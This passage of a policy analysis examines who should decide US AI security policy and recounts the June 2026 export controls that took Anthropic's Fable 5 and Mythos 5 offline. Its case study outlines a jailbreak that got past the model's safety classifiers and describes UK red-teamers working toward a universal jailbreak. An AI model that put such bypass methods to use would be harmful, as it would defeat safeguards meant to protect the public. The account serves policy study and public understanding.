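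The evidence is tilted towards personalities, because anonymous sources like to talk about who dislikes whom and a clash attracts more readers than a gap in a statute. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed the June shutdown of Anthropic's models largely to bad communication, and quoted a source who said the company and the administration spoke "different languages." The same piece reported that the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. That access would have worried the administration even if it had been on excellent terms with Amodei.

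Zients and Wiles both ended up managing AI policy as chief of staff, under presidents of opposite parties, which suggests that their influence came from the office rather than the person. The change of chief of staff in November is a cleaner test of this than any of these accounts. Stephen Miller now holds the office and has no record on AI. If department heads bring him their AI proposals as they brought them to Wiles, the job explains most of her influence, but if they go to Clayton instead, more of it was personal.

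## Four views of who should decide

Knowing how Bessent, Wiles, Lutnick and Cairncross came to shape AI security policy doesn't settle whether they should have. People in and around Washington give four main answers to that question:

- Elected leaders and the aides they trust should decide, because they answer to voters and can act quickly.
- People from industry should have direct access to those leaders, because they know the technology and its markets.
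- Technical specialists in public service should have a protected role, because leaders cannot judge evidence that they do not understand.
- Whoever decides should follow published rules, because nobody can check a private decision.

These views are partly compatible. A law could leave the final choice to the president, have government scientists establish the facts, guarantee companies a hearing and require the criteria to be published, and most of the people below would accept some such mixture. They disagree when the president dislikes a test result, when a decision can't wait for a rule, or when a chief executive can reach the president but the government's own testers can't.

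### Elected leaders and their trusted aides

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, briefly stated the first view on CNBC in March 2026. Anthropic had refused to sign a contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Michael complained of depending on a supplier "who wants to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation," according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026). His complaint applies whether or not Anthropic's preferences were good, because voters did not elect its chief executive and cannot remove him.

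Some investors agree. Hoffman (2026), in *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind*, reports that David Ulevitch, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would not want officials to need his permission to run a command. Ulevitch sided with those who reason that "we elect leaders, leaders make laws" and who want people serving the country to have the best tools.

Scott Kupor has applied the same reasoning to the civil service. He runs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, and helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force. In February 2026 OPM issued a final rule that lets the president move career staff in policy-influencing posts into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, where they have few rights of appeal if their agency dismisses them. Kupor said in OPM's announcement that the rule "restores a basic principle of democratic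 governance," meaning that people who shape policy must answer for results. *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2025), which OPM had published in the Federal Register a year earlier, argued that career staff who pursue their own preferences instead of the elected president's agenda undermine democracy because they use public power without answering to voters. The rule covers the whole government and is not specific to AI, but it is the fullest official statement of the principle.

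*Presidential Administration* (Kagan, 2001) is the best scholarly defence of presidential control. Elena Kagan, a former aide to Bill Clinton who now sits on the Supreme Court, defended Clinton's habit of publicly ordering agencies to act and then presenting the results as his own.

Kagan argues first that the president is visible. Few people can tell who inside a department made a decision, but everyone knows who the president is, so they know whom to blame for an order he signs and announces. The president also has a national electorate, which gives him a reason to care about what most people want, while agency staff, interest groups and congressional committees all answer to narrower constituencies. Kagan relies less on election results than on a president's need for public support to get anything done in office, and she admits that presidents who cite a mandate often sound unconvincing.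 She thinks he needs that support even in a second term, because he wants a legacy and a chosen successor.

The rest of her argument is about effectiveness. A president can settle disputes between departments, rank one risk against another and move faster than a committee. She calls this quality "energy," a word she takes from Alexander Hamilton. This part of the argument suits AI security well, because Treasury worries about payment systems, Commerce about exports and the Pentagon about its suppliers, and no department head has the job of ranking these concerns. Trump stated an extreme version of the idea in September 2026, when he declared that the only AI regulation the country needs is a "strong and smart president," as Hindustan Times reported.

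Kagan admits that when she writes "the President" she often means his unelected staff. She answers that all his rivals for control rely on staff too, and that the White House is small enough for a president to manage. Trump claimed not to know about Wiles's April meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, which slightly weakens her second point.

#### Can the president give the order?

There is also a legal dispute, because Congress usually gives a power to a named official, such as a department head, and not to the president. Legal scholars disagree about what the president may do with a power of that kind:

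- Some think the Constitution gives him full control over every official who carries out federal law. Lawyers call this the theory of the unitary executive.
- Kagan thinks the Constitution leaves the matter largely to Congress, but that courts should presume Congress meant to let the president give orders, unless it said otherwise or made the agency independent. She compares the department head to a ship's captain. Nobody would read regulations that put the captain in charge of the ship as stopping his superior from instructing him.
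- Peter Strauss, in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007), sets out the rival positions and belongs to the camp that sees the president as only an overseer unless Congress has directly authorised him to decide. On that reading he can demand reports and argue for a result, but the decision belongs to the official whom Congress named.

Strauss and Kagan differ in practice over what happens when a department head disagrees with the president. In Strauss's view, a commerce secretary who thinks a restriction is unjustified can refuse to sign it, and the president then has to dismiss the secretary, which is public and politically difficult. In Kagan's, the president can direct the secretary to sign.

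#### What happens to expertise

The usual objection to White House control is that it pushes aside the law Congress passed and the expertise of agency specialists, who know more about a subject such as air pollution than anyone in the White House. Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) states this objection briefly.

Kagan anticipated both points. She replied that agencies often act for reasons other than expert knowledge, such as pressure from a congressional committee or a wish to protect their territory, so the choice is seldom between a politician and a neutral scientist. A president also has reason to listen to experts, because the public blames him when something goes wrong. She expected presidents and their staff to leave most technical questions alone, because they seldom know or care enough to interfere. As for the law, she relied on the courts to strike down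 orders that go further than a statute allows.

The reassurance about technical questions looks weaker for AI than it did for the regulations of the 1990s. It depended on presidents and their staff having little interest in these questions as well as little knowledge of them. Since Mythos, senior officials have taken a strong interest in particular models, and there is no sign that their knowledge has kept up.

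Kagan also set limits on her own argument. She wanted presidential influence to be open, because a president who works in secret is freer to serve narrow interests. She thought he had no good reason to displace purely scientific findings, and that he should stay out of decisions to prosecute and proceedings that settle the claims of one identifiable person or firm, where personal favours and vendettas are the greatest danger. Pierce (2026), in a symposium on how well the article has lasted, begins with these decisions about individual parties, which he says she covered in only a few paragraphs.

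Many AI security decisions fall within those limits. A restriction on a single model affects one company, depends on a test result, and may follow a private call. Kagan had formal hearings in mind, but her reasons also apply to an export letter. Her article therefore supports a president who announces how much risk from AI the country should accept, but gives much less support to one who decides in private whether a particular model is safe.

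Her claim that presidents follow broad public opinion is also doubtful in this field. Trump still defends data centres although polls show that most Americans oppose them in their own communities, according to Hindustan Times. Kagan might answer that voters can punish him for it, and Republicans did lose both houses of Congress that November. But voters in an election judge everything at once, so a president learns very little from the result about any one decision on AI.

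Reason, a libertarian magazine, thinks Anthropic was right to worry about surveillance, but it distrusts regulators as much as generals and would rather have companies build limits into their models. Michael would presumably like that even less, since the Pentagon can negotiate over a contract clause but not over a limit inside a model.

### Direct access for industry

The argument for giving executives access to officials is that officials make bad rules when they don't hear from the people who build and sell the technology. Few people argue explicitly that executives should be able to phone the president.

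Exporters had a similar complaint in 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security was limiting access to its advisory committees, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025). Lawyers and company officials said they struggled to get updates on licence applications or guidance on the rules, especially those on China. "We're all reading shadows on the wall," one lawyer said. The sources spoke anonymously and many have clients who want licences, so they are hardly neutral. Still, a company that can't find out what a rule means will either break it by accident or give up business that the rule allows.

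Kagan, who is critical of lobbyists, lists what interested parties can offer. They can supply facts the government lacks, warn of effects it hasn't foreseen, suggest cheaper ways to reach the same goal, and reveal how they are likely to respond. All of this applies to AI. For example, a developer may know that it can't reliably sort its users by nationality, so a ban on foreign users would shut out Americans too.

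Industry people also know who would gain from a policy. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, a senior Google executive, proposed an industry-funded standard-setting body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk raised objections with Trump. They asked who would choose the body's members and worried that it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three objectors run companies that compete or deal with those firms, but their point is serious, and an official without a background in the industry could easily have missed it.

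David Sacks has made the best-known arguments from this side, though most of them concern what the government should do, not whom it should consult. He says that a pause in AI development "would hand the frontier to China," according to Financial Express' *From ‘hoax’ to ‘AI Force’* (2026). He also thinks that fraud laws and product-liability law, which lets people sue the maker of a defective product that harms them, are largely sufficient for now. Jay Clayton, who favours a stronger government role than Sacks does, also wants close contact between companies and government. He called for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), so that officials stay informed without holding developers back.

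#### Whose interests the advice serves

The obvious objection is that the advisers have money at stake. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit. People on both sides of the AI debate have similar suspicions. Vance suspected the companies that asked for regulation in September of seeking their own benefit, and some administration officials privately looked into Sacks's businesses to see whether he could profit from blocking regulation. Political donations make the problem worse. A donation doesn't make the donor's advice wrong, but it makes it hard for others to know why the president listened to the donor. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife have given $25 million to Trump and organisations connected with him, and Huang has contributed to the new White House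 ballroom.

A narrower objection is that many of these advisers lack the knowledge that justifies their access. The Associated Press reported in a November 2026 story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that Sacks and Sriram Krishnan were experts in technology investment, not in the technical evaluation of AI models. An investor may know a good deal about whether a rule would drive start-ups out of business, but he knows roughly as much as the officials he advises about whether a particular jailbreak is dangerous.

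Defenders of access reply that the companies disagree with each other, so an official who listens to all of them can check one account against another. That works only if rivals get a similar hearing, and a call just before a signing leaves nobody time to respond. Officials have told AI executives that it is difficult to build consensus when chief executives go straight to Trump.

The other reply is that the government can check what it hears. Kupor has said that officials won't "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work," according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that independent auditors might report to company boards, and that officials could verify the results and take enforcement action. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, writes that Kupor and his colleagues think such reports would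 carry consequences under securities law comparable to government oversight, presumably because directors who hid a bad audit from investors could face lawsuits. But AI companies can currently limit what outside evaluators see, or choose not to use them, and the government would need people with the expertise to understand an audit before it could verify one.

### A protected role for technical specialists

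Caroline Siegel Singh, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press she hoped government could "put in nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy that serves the public. People who share this view worry less about specialists' policy opinions than about whether anyone involved in the decision can interpret test results.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press an example of why that is hard. When a tester asks an agent to book a flight, older methods check only whether it booked the right one. An agent can pass that check after making a huge mistake along the way, which the tester would find only by going through every step the agent took. A cabinet secretary who reads only that "the model passed" cannot tell which kind of test it was.

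The argument for protecting specialists is that leaders who can't read the evidence have to rely on somebody's summary, which gives its writer a large share of the decision. If the writer works for a company, the company has the influence. If the writer works for the government but could be fired over an unwelcome result, the result tends to drift towards what the boss wants, and the boss can't detect the drift. The specialist therefore needs some security, such as protection against dismissal, a separate budget or a right to publish.

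In broad terms, staff of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars with dummies inside, analyse the damage, publish the data and set national standards. Kagan would accept something similar for AI, at least on narrow questions of fact. She thought that overriding purely scientific findings would threaten the impartiality that makes government more effective and more legitimate.

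#### Job security and Schedule Policy/Career

Kupor's personnel rule bears directly on this argument, although he was not writing about AI. Federal News Network's *OPM’s Kupor defends Schedule Policy/Career, as finalization nears* (2026) reports that agencies expect to reclassify tens of thousands of staff, and that many federal workers fear the change will have a chilling effect and drive experts out. By OPM's count, about 94 per cent of the public comments opposed the proposal and 5 per cent supported it. The commenters are not a representative sample of the public, and many of them probably had jobs at stake.

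The most specific criticism is that whistleblowers in the new category will go through a process inside their own agency instead of to the independent Office of Special Counsel. Political appointees could therefore end up investigating complaints against themselves, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *What Schedule Policy/Career means for the federal workforce*. The rule prohibits political patronage, loyalty tests and political discrimination, but the agencies will enforce those prohibitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* reports that opponents have already gone to court.

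Kupor answers that anyone may disagree with the president, but that an employee who can't carry out his lawful instructions should resign or face removal. That is reasonable for employees who refuse to do their jobs. But a tester who reports that a model is dangerous, when the White House would like to see it released, hasn't refused an instruction, so Kupor's rule neither condemns nor protects them. It is also unclear how many AI testers would count as "policy-influencing." Someone who only measures what models can do might not, while someone who recommends where to draw a danger line probably would.

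#### Facts and judgements

The main objection to giving specialists more power is that the hard questions are not technical. Testing cannot establish how much risk of a cyberattack is worth accepting to stay ahead of China. Writing about regulators in general, Kagan argues that experts have no democratic warrant or special skill for such choices. Specialists also have career interests and institutional loyalties, and insulating them from presidential control can make them more dependent on the congressional committees that fund them.

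The standard reply is that specialists should establish the facts and politicians should make the choice. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and government, showed in *The Fifth Branch* (1990) why that division is hard to keep. She studied the scientific committees that advise American regulators on matters such as pollution and medicines. Regulators often ask questions that science can't yet answer, so the advisers fill the gaps with judgement, and opponents of the decision then attack the science. In her account, advice worked best when advisers and agencies negotiated the line between science and policy as they went along. She thought the realistic goal was a "serviceable truth," meaning knowledge that is sound enough to support a reasoned decision and doesn't sacrifice the people at risk by waiting for certainty.

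The classified cyber benchmark in Trump's June 2026 order illustrates this. How often a model breaks into a test network is a measurement, and the score above which a model needs special handling is a policy choice. But somebody also has to choose the network, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use. Those choices look technical, but any of them can move a model above or below that score. Jasanoff's work therefore supports giving specialists a secure place in the process, but not the claim that evidence alone can settle the decision.

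Protecting specialists from political interference can also leave them with nobody listening. CAISSI, the American testing centre, now reports informally to a White House office, and some people told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Both could happen at once, and a tester might reasonably accept some risk of interference in exchange for an audience.

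### Published rules

People who put rules first care less about who makes the decisions. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that decisions about AI matter so much that officials should explain them publicly, and that they are not doing so. He sees the choice of Clayton and Michael to lead the government's AI work as part of a push to treat model safety as a national security matter, which he thinks favours discretion and secrecy and crowds out consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

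Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a similar complaint about export controls at a July 2026 hearing. He said officials increasingly carry out major policy through private letters to individual companies rather than through transparent rules that apply equally to everyone (S&P Global, 2026). Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked at the same hearing whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

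Anthropic took this position on 12 June, the day Commerce restricted its two newest models. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but days before the restrictions its chief executive had already argued in an essay that government should have the power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against political favouritism. Rozenshtein (2026) quotes the essay in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and concludes that Congress should supply "meaningful standards and a defined process."

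#### What a published rule does

An American agency ordinarily makes a regulation by publishing a proposal, taking public comments, answering the important ones and issuing the final text. A court can later compare the decision with the record. An "is-informed" letter takes effect at once, without any of this.

A published rule lets companies find out in advance what would get a model blocked. It lets anyone compare two similar cases and ask why officials treated them differently, and it gives judges and congressional committees a standard to measure decisions against. Without a published standard, outsiders may be unable to tell a reasonable decision from a vindictive one, which is also bad for officials acting in good faith.

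When officials can decide in private, they can hide inaction as well as action. As of July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies count reported by S&P Global. That is one reason people who want tougher controls on China also ask for rules. In written testimony to senators on 11 June, David Feith, a former Trump administration official, said the country needed "stronger rules, tighter enforcement, and robust oversight" (Feith, 2026).

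Rules matter too because voluntary arrangements may not stay voluntary. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward under the June order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, replied that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. A company in that position bears most of the burdens of a licensing system without the rights that a licensing law would normally give it. The safety principles that AI companies signed in September, which Trump called "morally binding," have the opposite weakness, because courts can't enforce a moral obligation.

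Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* applies this way of thinking to the June restrictions. It argues that the legal instrument and the precedent matter more than the White House deliberations that took up much of the early coverage, because the officials will move on and their successors will inherit the instrument.

#### Rules that go out of date

In October, Kupor gave Curi the main objection, that the worst thing to do would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build on it a regulatory scheme that has unintended consequences. This is a real worry because AI changes quickly. Kessler told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security." According to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, Kessler also defended the June restrictions as a step towards objective,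 government-wide standards, meaning that the government had to act before setting general rules.

Kupor's objection is strong against a statute that names a particular test or score, which developers could make obsolete within months, but much weaker against rules of procedure. A law could specify who must sign a restriction, what evidence they must record, how soon the company gets to reply and where it can appeal, and none of that would go out of date when a new model appeared. Congress could leave the technical thresholds to an agency that revises them regularly. Kessler's defence depends on whether the standards actually follow. The Super Intelligence Force has until about the start of February 2027 to send Trump its recommendations.

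Kagan raises a more awkward problem for people who trust formal procedure. She wrote that agencies have usually done their real consulting in private before they publish a proposal, and that the comment period changes little. She also thought the ordinary process had become slow and rigid. If she is right about the private consulting, a published rule can have the same private origins as a letter, and supporters of rules would need to ask for disclosure of the meetings and calls that came before the proposal, as well as the proposal itself.

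The other standing objection is the need for secrecy, because a detailed public explanation of why a model is dangerous could help an attacker. This limits what officials can publish about the evidence, but they can still publish the criteria, the outcome and the name of the person responsible, and show the evidence to judges and members of Congress in private.

### The questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values. How much speed to give up for a fair hearing is a matter of judgement, and no case study will settle it. But people on all sides also make claims about how government works in practice, and evidence can bear on these:

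- Does technical knowledge change decisions? Supporters of protected specialists expect that officials who understand a test result will decide differently from officials who don't. People who put elected leaders first expect less difference, because they think the important choices are about values. The most useful evidence would be a case in which officials acted on a technical claim and specialists then examined it, especially if the decision changed afterwards.

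- Does private access correct decisions or distort them? A call from an executive corrects a decision if it brings in something true that the officials had missed. It distorts one if the caller is wrong or self-interested and nobody gets a chance to reply. Knowing who called is not enough to tell these apart. It is also necessary to know what the caller said, whether it was accurate, and whether people with the opposite view had already had their say.

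- Can government testers stay independent? They could lose their independence to the White House, which controls their jobs and money, or to the companies, which control access to the models. The test is what happens to an unwelcome finding: whether the testers publish it, whether officials use it, and whether the people who wrote it keep their posts. Britain provides a comparison here, since its AI Security Institute is also part of the government but has a much larger budget.

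- Do existing checks work? Kagan relied on the courts to stop presidents from exceeding the law, and on publicity to keep them honest. Sacks relies on liability law. If judges, Congress, ethics rules and records laws can expose a bad private decision and reverse it in time to matter, then discretion is much less dangerous than Toh and Meeks suppose. If they work only after the damage, or only for companies that can afford to sue, the case for binding rules in advance becomes much stronger. Checks that look adequate on paper can also fail because nobody outside knows there is anything to challenge.

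## Technical knowledge and the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, senior officials forced two AI models offline because of a technical finding that the most senior of them lacked the training to judge. Government specialists then worked on the problem for more than two weeks, and the restrictions ended. If technical knowledge changes decisions on AI security, the effect should be visible in this case.

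### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive security programme. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers to make it safe enough. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block anything that looks like help with hacking.

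Anthropic's relations with the government were already tense. Some weeks earlier it had sent officials a list of 111 organisations that were to get Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told them of about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, summarises Washington Post reporting that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company officials suspected of ties to China. Other outlets identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. This access had first led the White House to threaten export controls. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

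Anthropic says it had explicit government approval for the release. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company made the weaker claim that officials were notified of the date several times and did not object. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who say officials had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the June executive order.

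Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable, found a way around some of its safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. This account comes from two sources familiar with Amazon who spoke to Fortune.

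Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) instead quotes a person who said Amazon was answering an administration request for feedback. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for more once Jassy had raised the subject. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, though nobody has named them.

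On Friday morning Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, met Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, and other officials. Bessent joined remotely while travelling to Houston. A White House official told Politico that they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof."

They asked for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon. He then had three calls with about half a dozen officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and much less serious than a jailbreak that removes all safeguards. The officials urged him to withdraw the model. He asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision."

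The two sides disagree most about whether Anthropic had a real choice. A senior White House official said the controls came only after "begging them for hours to work with us." A person close to Anthropic said officials did not beg, but demanded that the company take the models down within 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. Axios' source at the company said the demand came in a 1 p.m. call, but Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after that deadline would have passed. Officials therefore probably kept talking after they set the deadline, and Anthropic probably heard it as an ultimatum.

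Trump personally authorised the restriction, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Quartz (2026). By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

### Why a limit on foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a licence requirement that the government sends to one company and doesn't publish. Commerce has used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, and Just Security notes that they often come before a broader public restriction on particular foreign parties. Lutnick's letter was much wider, requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

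The "deemed export" rule extended the restriction to people inside the United States. It treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt, but people on work visas are not. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's offices therefore needed a licence, just as a customer in Toronto did.

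Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, so the only sure way to comply was to switch the models off for everyone. A US official told Axios that when Amodei rang back that night, having realised that the letter meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Congress has given the government no general power to recall an AI model, so officials used their power over exports to get the same effect.

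Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A Commerce regulation allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

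Neither fits easily. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the letter covered all foreigners, including British and Japanese users. A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet exports anything. The user sends a request and gets an answer, but never receives the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learns in training. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export bureau advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

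Commerce's best reply is probably that access to a model may leak the technology itself if a foreign laboratory can train a copy on the model's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters by analogy that the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled software, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from a compiled program to its source code.

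Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter is "on very shaky legal ground." One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the restriction.

### How the models came back

The controls lasted 18 days.

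- **13 to 15 June.** Lutnick and Cairncross spoke by phone with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its head of policy. Anthropic flew three senior technical staff to Washington. On the Monday, company representatives met Cairncross, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, and Chris Fall, then director of CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre.
- **16 June.** These talks ended with the controls still in place.
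- **26 June.** Lutnick sent a second letter. He had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes it. The letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable stayed off.
- **30 June.** Lutnick withdrew the controls, and both models returned the next day.

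S&P Global calls this a partial reversal. That describes Mythos 5 fairly well, since Anthropic was still negotiating which of its partners could have it, especially abroad, but Fable returned to users worldwide.

After Trump signed the June order, officials told CAISI, the government's main civilian testing body, to stop similar testing work while they put the order into effect, according to Semafor. The instruction apparently came a few days before the first model that the order was meant for. Once the export controls were in force, CAISI staff spent weeks in meetings with Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic at first wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged its changes insufficient, a US official told Axios, and Anthropic made more.

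The main result was a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. However, Fable also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong." This is hard to reconcile with the official's account unless CAISI thought the old safeguards were strong and still wanted this particular gap closed, which is possible. It is also Anthropic's summary of the testers' view, and the company had good reason to choose the most favourable wording.

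According to early press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could get past. Many specialists in AI security say that no developer knows how to build those. Within two weeks, by the end of June, the government had accepted a filter that stops nearly all uses of one known technique. This change from an impossible demand to a feasible one is the best sign in the episode that technical knowledge changed what officials asked for.

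### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Amazon's researchers gave Fable code containing security flaws, some already public and others that they had planted. They asked for help in a way that the classifiers let through, and the model identified a number of the flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. The company said the classifiers had been blocking such harmless work because it sets them to refuse many requests that are probably innocent. This safety margin makes a mistake more likely to let through one of those requests than a dangerous one. Anthropic believes Amazon's technique only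 got through requests within that margin.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She helped create the Pentagon's first programme to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers had made requests that defenders make every day, since repairing a flaw requires finding it and then testing the repair. She predicted that no one could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse at defence. She was partly right, as Anthropic blocked the technique but somewhat hindered legitimate programmers in doing so.

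Anthropic chose Moussouris to read the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had seen it. Other security researchers signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, but by her account they had not yet read the report. Their letter is therefore good evidence that specialists disliked the controls, but weak evidence about the finding.

Officials described the same report very differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." An administration official told Axios that they did not see other models as national security threats because none reached the level Mythos had set. This helps explain why Amodei failed to persuade officials by pointing out that weaker models could do the same. If the danger lies in the model behind the filter, any hole in the filter is alarming, even one that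 has let only trivial things through so far.

Some independent evidence supported that worry. Xander Davies, who leads the UK AI Security Institute team that tries to break models' safeguards, wrote on the day of Fable's release that his team had got malicious answers out of it within hours. After two more days of work, the model would sometimes carry out several steps of a malicious task. He called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be correct, but a minister's impression would have depended heavily on which one they read.

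Anthropic has much better evidence than the officials on Amazon's specific finding. It named the models it tested and said what they did, while officials have only described how serious the problem was. The officials' wider worry about Fable's filters was reasonable, but Anthropic had said at launch that someone would probably find jailbreaks, and the government let the launch go ahead.

The jailbreak may also not have been the only reason for the controls. On the night of the letter, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to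 Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their conversations. If either reason carried much weight, it mattered less whether Amazon's finding was minor, and more skill in reading jailbreak reports might not have changed the outcome.

### Kessler's testimony

Kessler gave the fullest account on the record to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He confirmed that the restriction had not gone through an interagency review and said it didn't need one. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application, but an "is-informed" letter does not require their agreement.

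Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, asked about Jassy, and Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global. He said the basis was an official evaluation of how risky it would be for the model to spread. When she asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of Commerce, CAISI.

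His denial may be literally true, because a call can prompt an evaluation that then justifies the decision. But Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday afternoon, leaving about a day for the evaluation. The only check anyone has described in that time is the NSA's look at Amazon's findings. No published account describes CAISI testing the technique before the letter, and officials had recently told CAISI to stop such work. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed," which could mean Friday morning or the following week.

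Kessler's claim that no review was necessary is also open to question. It holds for the regulation on military-intelligence users, but Commerce relied on the emerging-technology section of the 2018 act as well. Four House members, two from each party, had written to Lutnick in June that this section requires an interagency process and public notice. They asked whether the department had met those requirements and, if not, what allowed it to bypass them.

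Skipping the review probably made the order worse. Officials from several departments joined Friday's calls, but the accounts of that day don't mention anyone from the State Department. A reviewer there would presumably have asked why the order treated allies like adversaries. Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California researcher whom Reuters described as a supporter of export controls on advanced AI, made that objection within two days. He said the order "was not well thought-out" because it barred even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from research, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). Some of the people who lost access may have been the ones best able to fix the problem. Commerce took two weeks to correct this.

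### How much Bessent mattered

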